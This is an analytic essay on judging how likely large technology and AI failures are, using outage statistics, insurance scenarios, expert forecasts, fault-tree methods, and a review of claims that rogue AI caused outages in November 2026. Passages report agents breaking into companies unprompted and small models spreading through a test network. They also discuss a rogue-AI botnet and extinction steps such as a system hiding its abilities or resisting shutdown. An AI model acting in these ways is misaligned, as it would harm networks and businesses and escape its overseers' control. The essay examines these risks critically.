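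Researchers disagree about why blackout sizes follow a power law. One explanation is that demand keeps growing while engineers reinforce only the weakest lines, so the grid always runs near its limits. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* instead attributes the pattern to city sizes, which follow a power law with a similar exponent, 1.37. If so, the blackout exponent may not apply to cloud outages, because a cloud service's customers are not grouped by city.

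Studies of cyber losses give lower exponents, which make huge losses more likely. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008), Maillart and Sornette found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data was lost in a single breach. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites later studies that put cyber losses at 0.6 to 0.7. It also cites a study of banks' losses from errors, fraud and system failures, which found exponents from 0.7 to 1.2 in eight lines of business.

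If the exponent is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average loss, and a single new event can exceed all the earlier ones combined. On Maillart and Sornette's figures, doubling the length of the record multiplies the total loss by about 2.7, because a longer record is likely to include a larger extreme event.

All of these exponents come from data that include more than machine failures. Storms cause many of the American blackouts, and attackers cause many of the data breaches. Most of the studies also measure size in customers, electricity or personal records, and the cost in dollars need not grow at the same rate.

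### Does the tail end somewhere?

Every real system has a largest possible failure. A blackout, for example, cannot cut off more customers than the grid serves. Researchers disagree about whether the power law holds almost up to that limit or stops holding well below it.

Some research on data breaches supports an early cut-off. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) describes studies that fitted breach sizes with a power law cut off at both ends, or with a log-normal curve, which eventually falls faster than any power law. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest possible breach involves about 20 times as many records at an organisation ten times as large, so the limit rises as companies grow.

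By contrast, *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly fitted a distribution with a tail so heavy that its average is infinite. This means the data showed no clear upper limit on losses, though one must exist because the world has a finite amount of money to lose.

A simple way to add a cut-off is to multiply the power law by e^(−(x − 1)/c), where x is the loss in billions of dollars and c sets where the steep fall begins. If α is 1 and c is 20, the average wait for a $100 billion failure rises from 50 years to about 7,000. At $16 billion, the highest estimate for the Microsoft outage, the same cut-off only halves the chance, a difference too small to detect from a few large outages. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) warns that even the fit of an ordinary power law may depend on how short the record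 is.

Extending the curve can also make the largest failures seem rarer than they are. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) simulated cascading failures in power networks. In small networks with few connections, blackout sizes roughly followed a power law, with a sharp drop-off at the largest sizes. Many networks with more connections collapsed completely, which a curve fitted to the smaller blackouts would not have predicted.

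### Lloyd's payment scenario

Insurers have no record of trillion-dollar losses to work from, so they estimate the cost of hypothetical events. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on a scenario in which a cyberattack disrupts a major payment system. In the scenario, the world economy loses $3.5 trillion over five years, a weighted average of three versions that range from $2.2 trillion for the mildest to $16 trillion for the most extreme.

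Even the mildest version of the payment attack causes losses 22 times the threshold for a major disaster, and the most extreme passes the financial threshold for a global catastrophe. But Lloyd's counts lost economic output, which the standard figures for natural disasters mostly leave out. Lloyd's *Human pandemic scenario* uses the same measure, so it is a fairer comparison. Its pandemic costs $13.6 trillion, almost four times as much as the payment attack. Output recovers fully from the attack by the third year, according to Lloyd's *Economic impact*.

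The published probabilities are inconsistent. Lloyd's gives the three versions a 3.32, 0.50 and 0.12 percent chance of happening within five years, but also calls them one-in-30-year, one-in-200-year and one-in-1,000-year events. A one-in-30-year event has about a 15 percent chance of happening within five years, so the percentages appear to be yearly chances mislabelled as five-year chances. The chance that at least one version will happen within five years is about 18 percent if they are mislabelled and about 4 percent if they are not.

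All three versions assume an attacker. Lloyd's *Illuminating cyber crime* describes attackers disabling important systems such as payment platforms in the mildest version, and also stealing and altering data in the most extreme. A bad update could stop a payment platform too, so the scenario gives some idea of what a long accidental stoppage might cost. But its probability can't be used to estimate how likely an accident is, because it depends on what attackers can and want to do.

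*Cloud Down* (2018), an older study by Lloyd's and the modelling company AIR Worldwide, considers something closer to an ordinary failure. It estimates that American businesses would lose roughly $7 billion to $15 billion if a leading cloud provider went offline for three to six days. Companies depend more on cloud services now, but the loss would have to be about seven times the top of that range to reach $100 billion. The estimate is far below the one for the payment scenario partly because it covers only the United States, while the payment scenario counts losses across the world economy over five years.

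Lloyd's has a commercial interest in these figures, because more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums go through its market and an alarming scenario may persuade companies to buy cover. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that the researchers did not consider the attack likely, and that British government research had also found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

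### Why insurers have begun to exclude AI

Many business liability policies did not mention AI, so they might have covered harm from an AI system by default, which insurers call "silent" cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. According to the law firm Fenwick, one exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and some other harms arising from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked for such wording.

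Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that by July 2026, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. When insurers began adding them, analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI knew of no insurance claims from failures of large language models, according to Reinsurance News.

Insurance works best when losses are independent. A company that insures 10,000 houses in different towns can predict its yearly fire claims fairly well. If 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, one fault could bring claims from all of them in the same week.

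A very heavy tail makes this worse, because pooling stops helping even when the losses are independent. With an exponent of 0.7, the average loss per policy in a pool of 100 is typically about seven times the typical loss on a single policy, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an enormous loss. An insurer can protect itself by capping each payment, but someone else then bears the rest of the loss.

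The exclusions therefore show that insurers cannot price AI failures with confidence, not that they expect a catastrophe. An insurer also loses little money by excluding a risk if few customers object, and it can sell separate AI cover later. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* accepts that insurers struggle to measure the risk but argues that they should reward customers who manage it well instead of excluding it.

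### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Forecasters can consider events that have no loss record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) introduced the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

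The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 percent and about 2 percent. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. A later project recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

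Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent.

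This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI was. Someone who correctly predicts how quickly AI will improve could also still be wrong about how much harm it will do.

### Newer forecasts of deaths and losses

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public again in May and June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert forecast is a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median is 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public.

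The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts this time. The two groups seem to disagree much less about whether AI will cause a serious accident than about whether it could kill a large part of humanity. But the threshold combines two very different sizes of event. A single crash that killed 50 people would count, so we can't infer much from the 62 percent about the likelihood of a major disaster. The event could also be an attack rather than a failure. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as likely causes.

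Two questions on the forecasting website Metaculus address failures more directly. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the other covers events with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* says that both exclude harm that a person ordered an AI system to do and harm from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. By October 2025, the forecasts were 80 percent for the first question and 40 percent for the second, as listed alongside dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023). The second forecast came from only 41 people and had been 25 percent when there were 36.

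In a third survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of these risks, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10 percent or more if companies and governments took no extra precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

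| Forecast | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | AI malfunction: 100 deaths or $1 billion | before 2032 | 80 percent |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction: 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | before 2032 | 40 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI-driven event: 50 deaths or $100 billion | by 2031 | about 16 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | the same | by 2050 | 62 percent |
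| Saeri and colleagues | catastrophe from AI's "dangerous capabilities" | 2025 to 2030 | 21.5 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI catastrophe that kills over 10 percent of humanity | by 2050 | 1 percent if AI progress is slow, 5 percent if rapid |

The 16 percent combines two answers. Experts gave a 62 percent chance that the event would happen by 2050 and, if it did, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031.

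These forecasts are inconsistent. Nearly every event that meets the second Metaculus threshold would also meet the Forecasting Research Institute's lower one, yet the Metaculus forecast is more than twice as high for a similar period. Saeri and colleagues used the same $100 billion threshold for losses but set the death threshold at 1 million instead of 50. Even so, their experts gave a single type of risk a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, more than the institute's 16 percent for AI as a whole. Saeri and colleagues' figure is higher partly because they reported averages, which a few very high estimates can raise, and also counted political harm. They describe their figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies, and warn against combining the 18 risks into one total.

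Very small groups can produce impossible figures. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found a 56 percent chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people and a 55 percent chance that one would kill at least 1,000. The second figure can't be lower than the first, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Fewer than 15 people had bet on each question.

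### What each method can estimate

Records of past losses are most useful for judging the likelihood of familiar kinds of failure that are only somewhat larger than those already seen. A $100 billion outage would be about six times the highest estimate for Microsoft's outage, so extending a curve fitted to past losses that far is risky but not absurd. A $10 trillion failure would be about 600 times that estimate, and the calculated probability would depend almost entirely on the exponent and cut-off chosen for the curve. Outage records are also nearly useless for estimating deaths, because most contain no death counts.

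Scenarios can cover losses in the trillions because their designers trace how damage would spread through an economy. Scenarios are more useful for estimating the cost of an event than its probability, which is still a matter of judgement.

Only the forecasters try to allow for machines that behave differently from past ones. If the exponent is 1 and two failures a year cost at least $1 billion, the chance of one costing more than $200 billion between October 2025 and the end of 2031 would be about 6 percent. Metaculus users gave 40 percent for AI malfunctions alone, although their question also counts malfunctions that cause 1,000 deaths. The 41 forecasters may expect AI to make large failures much more common, which a curve fitted to past blackouts could not show, or they may be wrong.

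Estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe rest mostly on judgement. Carlsmith multiplies probabilities he assigned himself, and the model of inadvertent nuclear war depends on a guess about how a president would react to a false alarm. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 1 to 5 percent is for an AI-caused event that kills a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. That is about 80 times the threshold for a global catastrophe, so the figure is too low for an AI-caused event that kills at least 10 million. How much too low is unclear, because the institute did not ask about events of that size.

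## How can a plausible failure be told from a speculative one?

A government may have to decide whether to prepare for a rogue botnet or an accidental nuclear war long before anyone can reliably estimate how likely either is. Philosophers have debated which unobserved dangers deserve attention, and engineers have developed ways to examine a danger step by step.

### From "if" to "then"

In his 2007 paper *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized the way people argued about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A writer might start with a remote possibility, such as a cure for ageing, and argue that if we could make people immortal, withholding the treatment would be like murder. The writer would soon drop the "if" and treat the cure as achievable, so that anyone who doubted the research would succeed seemed complicit in killing. Nordmann thought that people have a limited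 supply of moral concern and shouldn't waste it on incredible futures.

It is easy to make the same mistake about machines. It is reasonable to say that governments should restrict AI agents if the agents could hijack the whole internet, but saying that governments must restrict them because they will hijack it is a much stronger claim that needs evidence.

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, Rebecca Roache argued that the most probable problems are not always the most important, and that a society that refuses to discuss unlikely problems will be unprepared if they occur. Thinking about a strange future can also help people work out what they value. Her reply justifies discussing remote dangers, but it doesn't show which ones are worth spending money on.

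Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, tried to narrow the field. Almost any action might possibly end in disaster. Building a bridge between Denmark and Sweden could start a nuclear war through some chain of events that nobody can foresee, but so could a decision not to build it. With no reason to take one possibility more seriously than the other, a planner can ignore both. In *Decision Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996), Hansson gave four considerations that make a mere possibility more worthy of attention:

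- Acting involves much more uncertainty than not acting, as when someone introduces a new species of earthworm.
- The action is new. Physicists dismissed the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth partly because cosmic rays with as much energy or more already strike the planet.
- Nothing is known to limit the effects in space or time.
- The action disturbs a complex system, such as the climate, that may never return to its earlier balance.

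An AI agent with unrestricted internet access raises at least the first three concerns, while a new payroll program raises almost none. But Hansson's considerations are only a way to choose which possibilities to study further. Grey goo would have raised all four concerns, and experts set it aside once they worked out that nobody had a good reason to build it.

### The worst case worth preparing for

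Emergency planners can't prepare for everything, so Britain's National Risk Register, the public version of the government's list of serious dangers, describes a "reasonable worst case" for each one. This is the worst version that officials consider plausible after discarding highly unlikely variations. They estimate how likely it is over the next five years, or the next two if the danger is an attack. One scenario is the failure of Great Britain's entire electricity transmission network. That has never happened, but national grids have collapsed elsewhere.

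The method depends on which scenarios officials discard. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, the reasonable worst case was 65,000 British deaths, and 457 people died. In the 2017 register, the scenario for a new infectious disease other than flu involved up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 then killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The register had a far worse scenario for pandemic flu, but the preparations for flu did not suit Covid-19 well. In 2024, the official inquiry recommended that planners consider a wider range of scenarios for each danger instead of relying on one.

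The nuclear industry uses a similar idea, the design-basis accident, which a plant must be able to withstand without endangering the public. A standard example is the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe. But an event outside the design basis may defeat every protection at once. Engineers at the Fukushima plant in Japan had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The one in March 2011 was about 14 metres high and flooded most of the emergency generators.

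### How a fault tree works

To build a fault tree, like the one for inadvertent nuclear war, an analyst starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. If two independent faults must both occur, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, as with the two cooling pumps. If either fault is enough to cause the accident, the analyst calculates the chance that at least one occurs, as in Manheim's formula for a system that needs all its parts.

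At the Buncefield fuel depot, petrol could overflow only if the tank's gauge stuck and a separate safety switch failed. The gauge had stuck 14 times in the 15 weeks before the explosion, or about 50 times a year. If every one of these faults came while the tank was filling and nobody noticed, a switch that failed once in 1,000 attempts would let the tank overflow about once in 20 years. But the switch needed a padlock to hold its lever in the working position, and staff who did not know this had left the padlock off. The switch could not work, so a single unnoticed gauge fault while the tank was filling was enough to cause an overflow. An analyst who knew about both devices but not the padlock would have thought the depot far safer than it was.

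In 1975 Norman Rasmussen and his team used fault trees to estimate that an American reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. They also found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that reactors were designed to withstand. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The accident at Three Mile Island a year later involved a small leak and human errors.

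Since then, accidents have badly damaged the cores of five large power reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Comparison with the study's estimate is rough, because many of the world's reactors differ from those in the study and one tsunami accounted for three of the five damaged cores. Still, Rasmussen's study was more useful for finding a reactor's weak points than for predicting how often a core would melt.

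### Step-by-step methods for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues modified this approach for AI systems in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors begin with a system's features, such as its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use. They trace how each feature could lead to harm, and also work backwards from possible harms to their causes. For each pathway, they choose a broad band of likelihood and severity and write down their evidence and assumptions, so that critics can see which assumptions to challenge. But AI has no equivalent of the failure records for pumps and valves, so assessors choose the bands mostly by judgement.

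Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws similar pathways without calculating probabilities. Chin separates the hazard, the event that releases it and the consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a germ, and the consequence is mass death. Chin also compares each danger with a historical precedent, and criticizes most descriptions of extinction by AI as vague because they lack concrete steps from what systems can do now to what they would have to do to cause it.

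*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out the stages that an account of AI eliminating humanity would need to cover. An AI system or its user starts something dangerous, which has serious effects in the real world and then spreads widely. People fail to stop it, and it becomes a catastrophe for civilisation. Efforts to preserve or rebuild what remains also fail, and humanity then dies out or permanently loses its future. Each transition needs separate evidence, because proving that a system can do serious harm doesn't establish that nobody could stop it.

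By this standard, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence only for the early steps. Agents started something dangerous and had real but limited effects. They did not spread widely, and the company removed them within days. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking one pathway does not remove the danger if there are others. Their method can expose a missing step, but because they don't estimate probabilities, it can't show whether a danger is more likely than an earthquake.

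All these pathways can miss accidents in which every machine runs as programmed, such as the AWS outage of 2025. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis for such cases. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances and why a controller might give them.

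This method applies well to the FAA ground stop. Forcing a router to accept its settings may be harmless on a sound line, but the technician in Arkansas didn't know that the fibre had a fault. An analyst could have asked in advance how a technician would find out about such a fault. Barrett, Bruvere and their co-authors have not yet extended their analysis to systems with several AI agents, so it doesn't cover attacks like the one in July. They also leave open whether it would work for AI far more capable than people.

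### When the argument itself may be wrong

A careful analysis may conclude that a disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that the analysis itself is far more likely than that to contain a serious mistake. The overall probability has to include both cases:

chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

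Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 if it is wrong. Then:

(1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The danger is about 1,000 times greater than the argument implied, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb made such a mistake in 1954. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

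The result depends on both of the added numbers, and neither is easy to estimate:

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Chance of disaster if it is | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 1.1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 in a billion |

The last row shows the value of a second argument. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Physicists had two kinds of argument for the safety of particle accelerators, one from theory and one from cosmic rays. As with backup pumps, the benefit shrinks if both arguments rely on the same assumption.

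The calculation can also lower an alarming estimate. If an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, but has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe would be 1 percent if it were wrong, the overall chance is about 21 percent. Ord and his co-authors' point is therefore a reason to distrust extreme estimates, whether high or low, and doesn't imply that every tiny risk is actually large.

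### Six questions to ask about a predicted disaster

These methods and the past failures suggest six questions:

1. Has anyone observed each step? The steps may come from separate events, but every one needs its own evidence.
2. Is the hazard large enough? The petrol in one tank can't destroy a city, whatever goes wrong with the gauge.
3. Which barriers must fail together? Several safeguards may share a power supply, a supplier or a missing padlock.
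4. How long until repair? Most outages become deadly or ruinous only if they last.
5. What evidence would count against the claim? If its supporters can't name any, they are not making a forecast that anyone can test.
6. Who gains if people believe it, and who gains if they don't? A motive is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not make a claim false.

A failure is plausible if people have observed every necessary step, even on a smaller scale or in different events, and speculative if at least one step is supported only by argument. The table applies the first four questions to five possible failures.

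| Failure | What nobody has observed | Size of the hazard | Barriers that must fail together | Time until repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week-long cloud outage | a leading provider down everywhere for a week | $49 billion to $112 billion at Microsoft's daily losses | regional separation, backups and repair tools | a week, by assumption |
| Car-fleet fault | millions of moving cars failing at once | 5 to 4,000 deaths in the earlier calculation | staged release, mechanical backups and drivers | too late for the first crashes |
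| False nuclear alarm | a leader launching because of one | about 360 million direct deaths in a full war | separate sensors, officers and a leader's caution | nobody can recall the missiles |
| Internet-wide botnet | agents spreading and surviving on that scale | hundreds of billions of dollars, in Amodei's view | varied software, limited computing power and clean-up | days for past attacks; otherwise unknown |
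| Extinction | every step after limited break-ins | all of humanity | nearly every human defence, including isolation | never |

### Applying the questions

Some cloud outages have been long and others widespread, but none has been both. In April 2022 a maintenance script at the software company Atlassian deleted the sites of 775 customers, some of whom waited two weeks to get them back. In May 2024 a mistake at Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, who could not see their accounts for about a week. Copies of the data with another provider helped UniSuper recover.

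For a leading provider to be down everywhere for a week, a fault would probably have to destroy data in many regions or disable the tools needed for repairs. Facebook briefly had the second problem in October 2021, when a faulty command disconnected its network for about six hours and also blocked its engineers' usual ways of reaching the equipment. Regular tests in which a provider rebuilt a whole region within a day would be good evidence against a week-long outage. Tests that outsiders can watch would be more convincing than statements from insurers, who profit from fear of such an outage, or from cloud companies, who profit from confidence. The failure is plausible, but it would be a major disaster only if Kovrr's estimate of Microsoft's losses is closer to the truth than Anderson's.

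Bad updates have also reached cars. In October 2025, owners of some Jeep Wrangler hybrids reported that their cars lost power while moving after a software update, which Jeep withdrew. No fault has struck a whole fleet at the same moment, although hidden faults with a shared trigger are common enough in other software. In most cars the driver can still steer and brake, with more effort, if the electronics fail, but a few new models have no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. A manufacturer could rule out much of the danger by proving that no single update can change the steering, the brakes and their backups. Without that proof, a severe incident is plausible, but a major disaster would need an unusually dangerous fault at a busy hour.

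Accidental nuclear war is hard to classify. Warning systems have repeatedly reported attacks that did not exist, crews have prepared to respond, and at least one alarm reached a president, but nobody has launched a weapon as a result. Because that last step has never happened, accidental nuclear war is speculative by the strict test. It still deserves far more attention than most plausible failures, because leaders have trained for the decision to launch and the weapons are ready. Armed forces have a reason to play the danger down, and disarmament campaigners have a reason to stress it. If NORAD published its alarm records since the mid-1980s and they showed that serious false alarms had become very rare, that would be evidence against the danger.

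Fewer of the steps needed for an internet-wide botnet have been demonstrated. Agents have broken into companies without instructions, and small models have spread through a simplified test network, but none has spread and survived on the open internet. Amodei's warning would be weakened most if highly capable agents repeatedly failed to spread across a large, varied test network. His company benefits if customers think its models are powerful, and it may also benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals. But warning that its own product might wreck the internet is an unusual way to attract customers. The botnet remains speculative, though researchers could test several of its steps within months.

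Extinction by AI is the most speculative of the five. No experiment can show people failing to recover from a catastrophe, so the evidence will always be partial. Researchers can still test some of the earlier steps, such as whether a system hides its abilities or resists being switched off. Consistently reassuring results would weaken the case, although a believer could reply that a clever enough system would pass the tests. The RAND study found that a simple malfunction would not be enough to cause extinction. The reasoning of Ord and his co-authors implies that much of the remaining risk from malfunctions is the chance that the study is wrong. Here too, there are motives both to exaggerate the risk and to dismiss it, since AI companies can use talk of extinction to seem important and talk of "science fiction" to avoid regulation.

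### Did rogue AI cause the November outages?

After the outages of November 2026, people could compare a dramatic claim with later findings. On 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that he believed "the SI" was behind the failures, using the administration's preferred term for AI, which stands for "super intelligence". Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, reports that Mullin got the theory from a technology industry contact whom he would not name. The contact said that programs that write and repair their own code were changing things too fast for other systems to keep up.

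The headline on Lichtenberg's article said that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI", which Mullin had not claimed. In the same interview he almost ruled out a cyberattack and called the incidents "all individually unrelated". An attack by a rogue AI would be a cyberattack, and a single culprit would make the incidents related. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that he named no AI program and offered no technical evidence.

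Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, told Lichtenberg that he had "the same intuition" as Mullin's contact. He doubted that the companies were fully candid and thought outside researchers might find more in public logs. His distrust was reasonable, because Microsoft sells AI products and would suffer if one had caused the outage, but the intuition he shared with Mullin's contact is not an observation of any step in the failure.

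The findings pointed to a different cause for each outage:

| Outage | What the operator or officials reported | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | a defect from July, extra traffic and missing capacity | none, according to Microsoft |
| FAA | a bad router installation and a faulty fibre line | none found |
| JPMorgan Chase | a software bug, which an FBI official traced to a release that day | possibly indirect, through rushed patches |
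| NSA | security patches | AI helped to find the flaw |

The evidence for Microsoft's explanation is fairly strong. Rediff's *Microsoft Massive Outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft's engineers had to restore the gateway's earlier code by hand. If removing a change ends a failure, the change was probably part of the cause. Some people had suspected that a new system for managing routes and airspace caused the FAA's ground stop, but Outlook India reports no link between the two.

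AI's role is clearest in the NSA outage. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that the NSA had been installing patches for a flaw that researchers had found with a great deal of help from AI. His public statement is better evidence than the earlier anonymous accounts of private briefings. It supports the earlier account of people working in a hurry but not the claim that an AI system acted on its own.

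Many people, including Clayton, thought the outages were so strange that they must have a common cause. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, quotes the journalist John Herrman, who thought the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence". Both views could be partly right. By a rough calculation, if large outages happened at random 20 times a year, a run of four within five days would begin about once every 18 years. At 40 a year, it would begin about once every 16 months. A wave of hurried patches could therefore raise the rate enough to make clusters common, even if no single fault connected the outages. People also notice and report more failures once they are looking for them, which makes any cluster seem larger.

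The rogue-AI claim is weakest on the question about evidence. Its supporters did not say what they expected investigators to find, while the ordinary explanations included dates, places and specific equipment that others could check. The sixth question is less decisive, because nearly everyone had something to gain. For example, transportation officials used the ground stop to argue for more money, as FedScoop reports.

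The FAA investigation was still under way when Congress heard the preliminary findings. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accused L3Harris of withholding network logs. The company replied that FAA officials had been able to read them at its headquarters since 14 November, according to Travel Noire. If the logs contained commands that no technician had entered, investigators would have to reconsider whether an AI agent or an intruder was involved.
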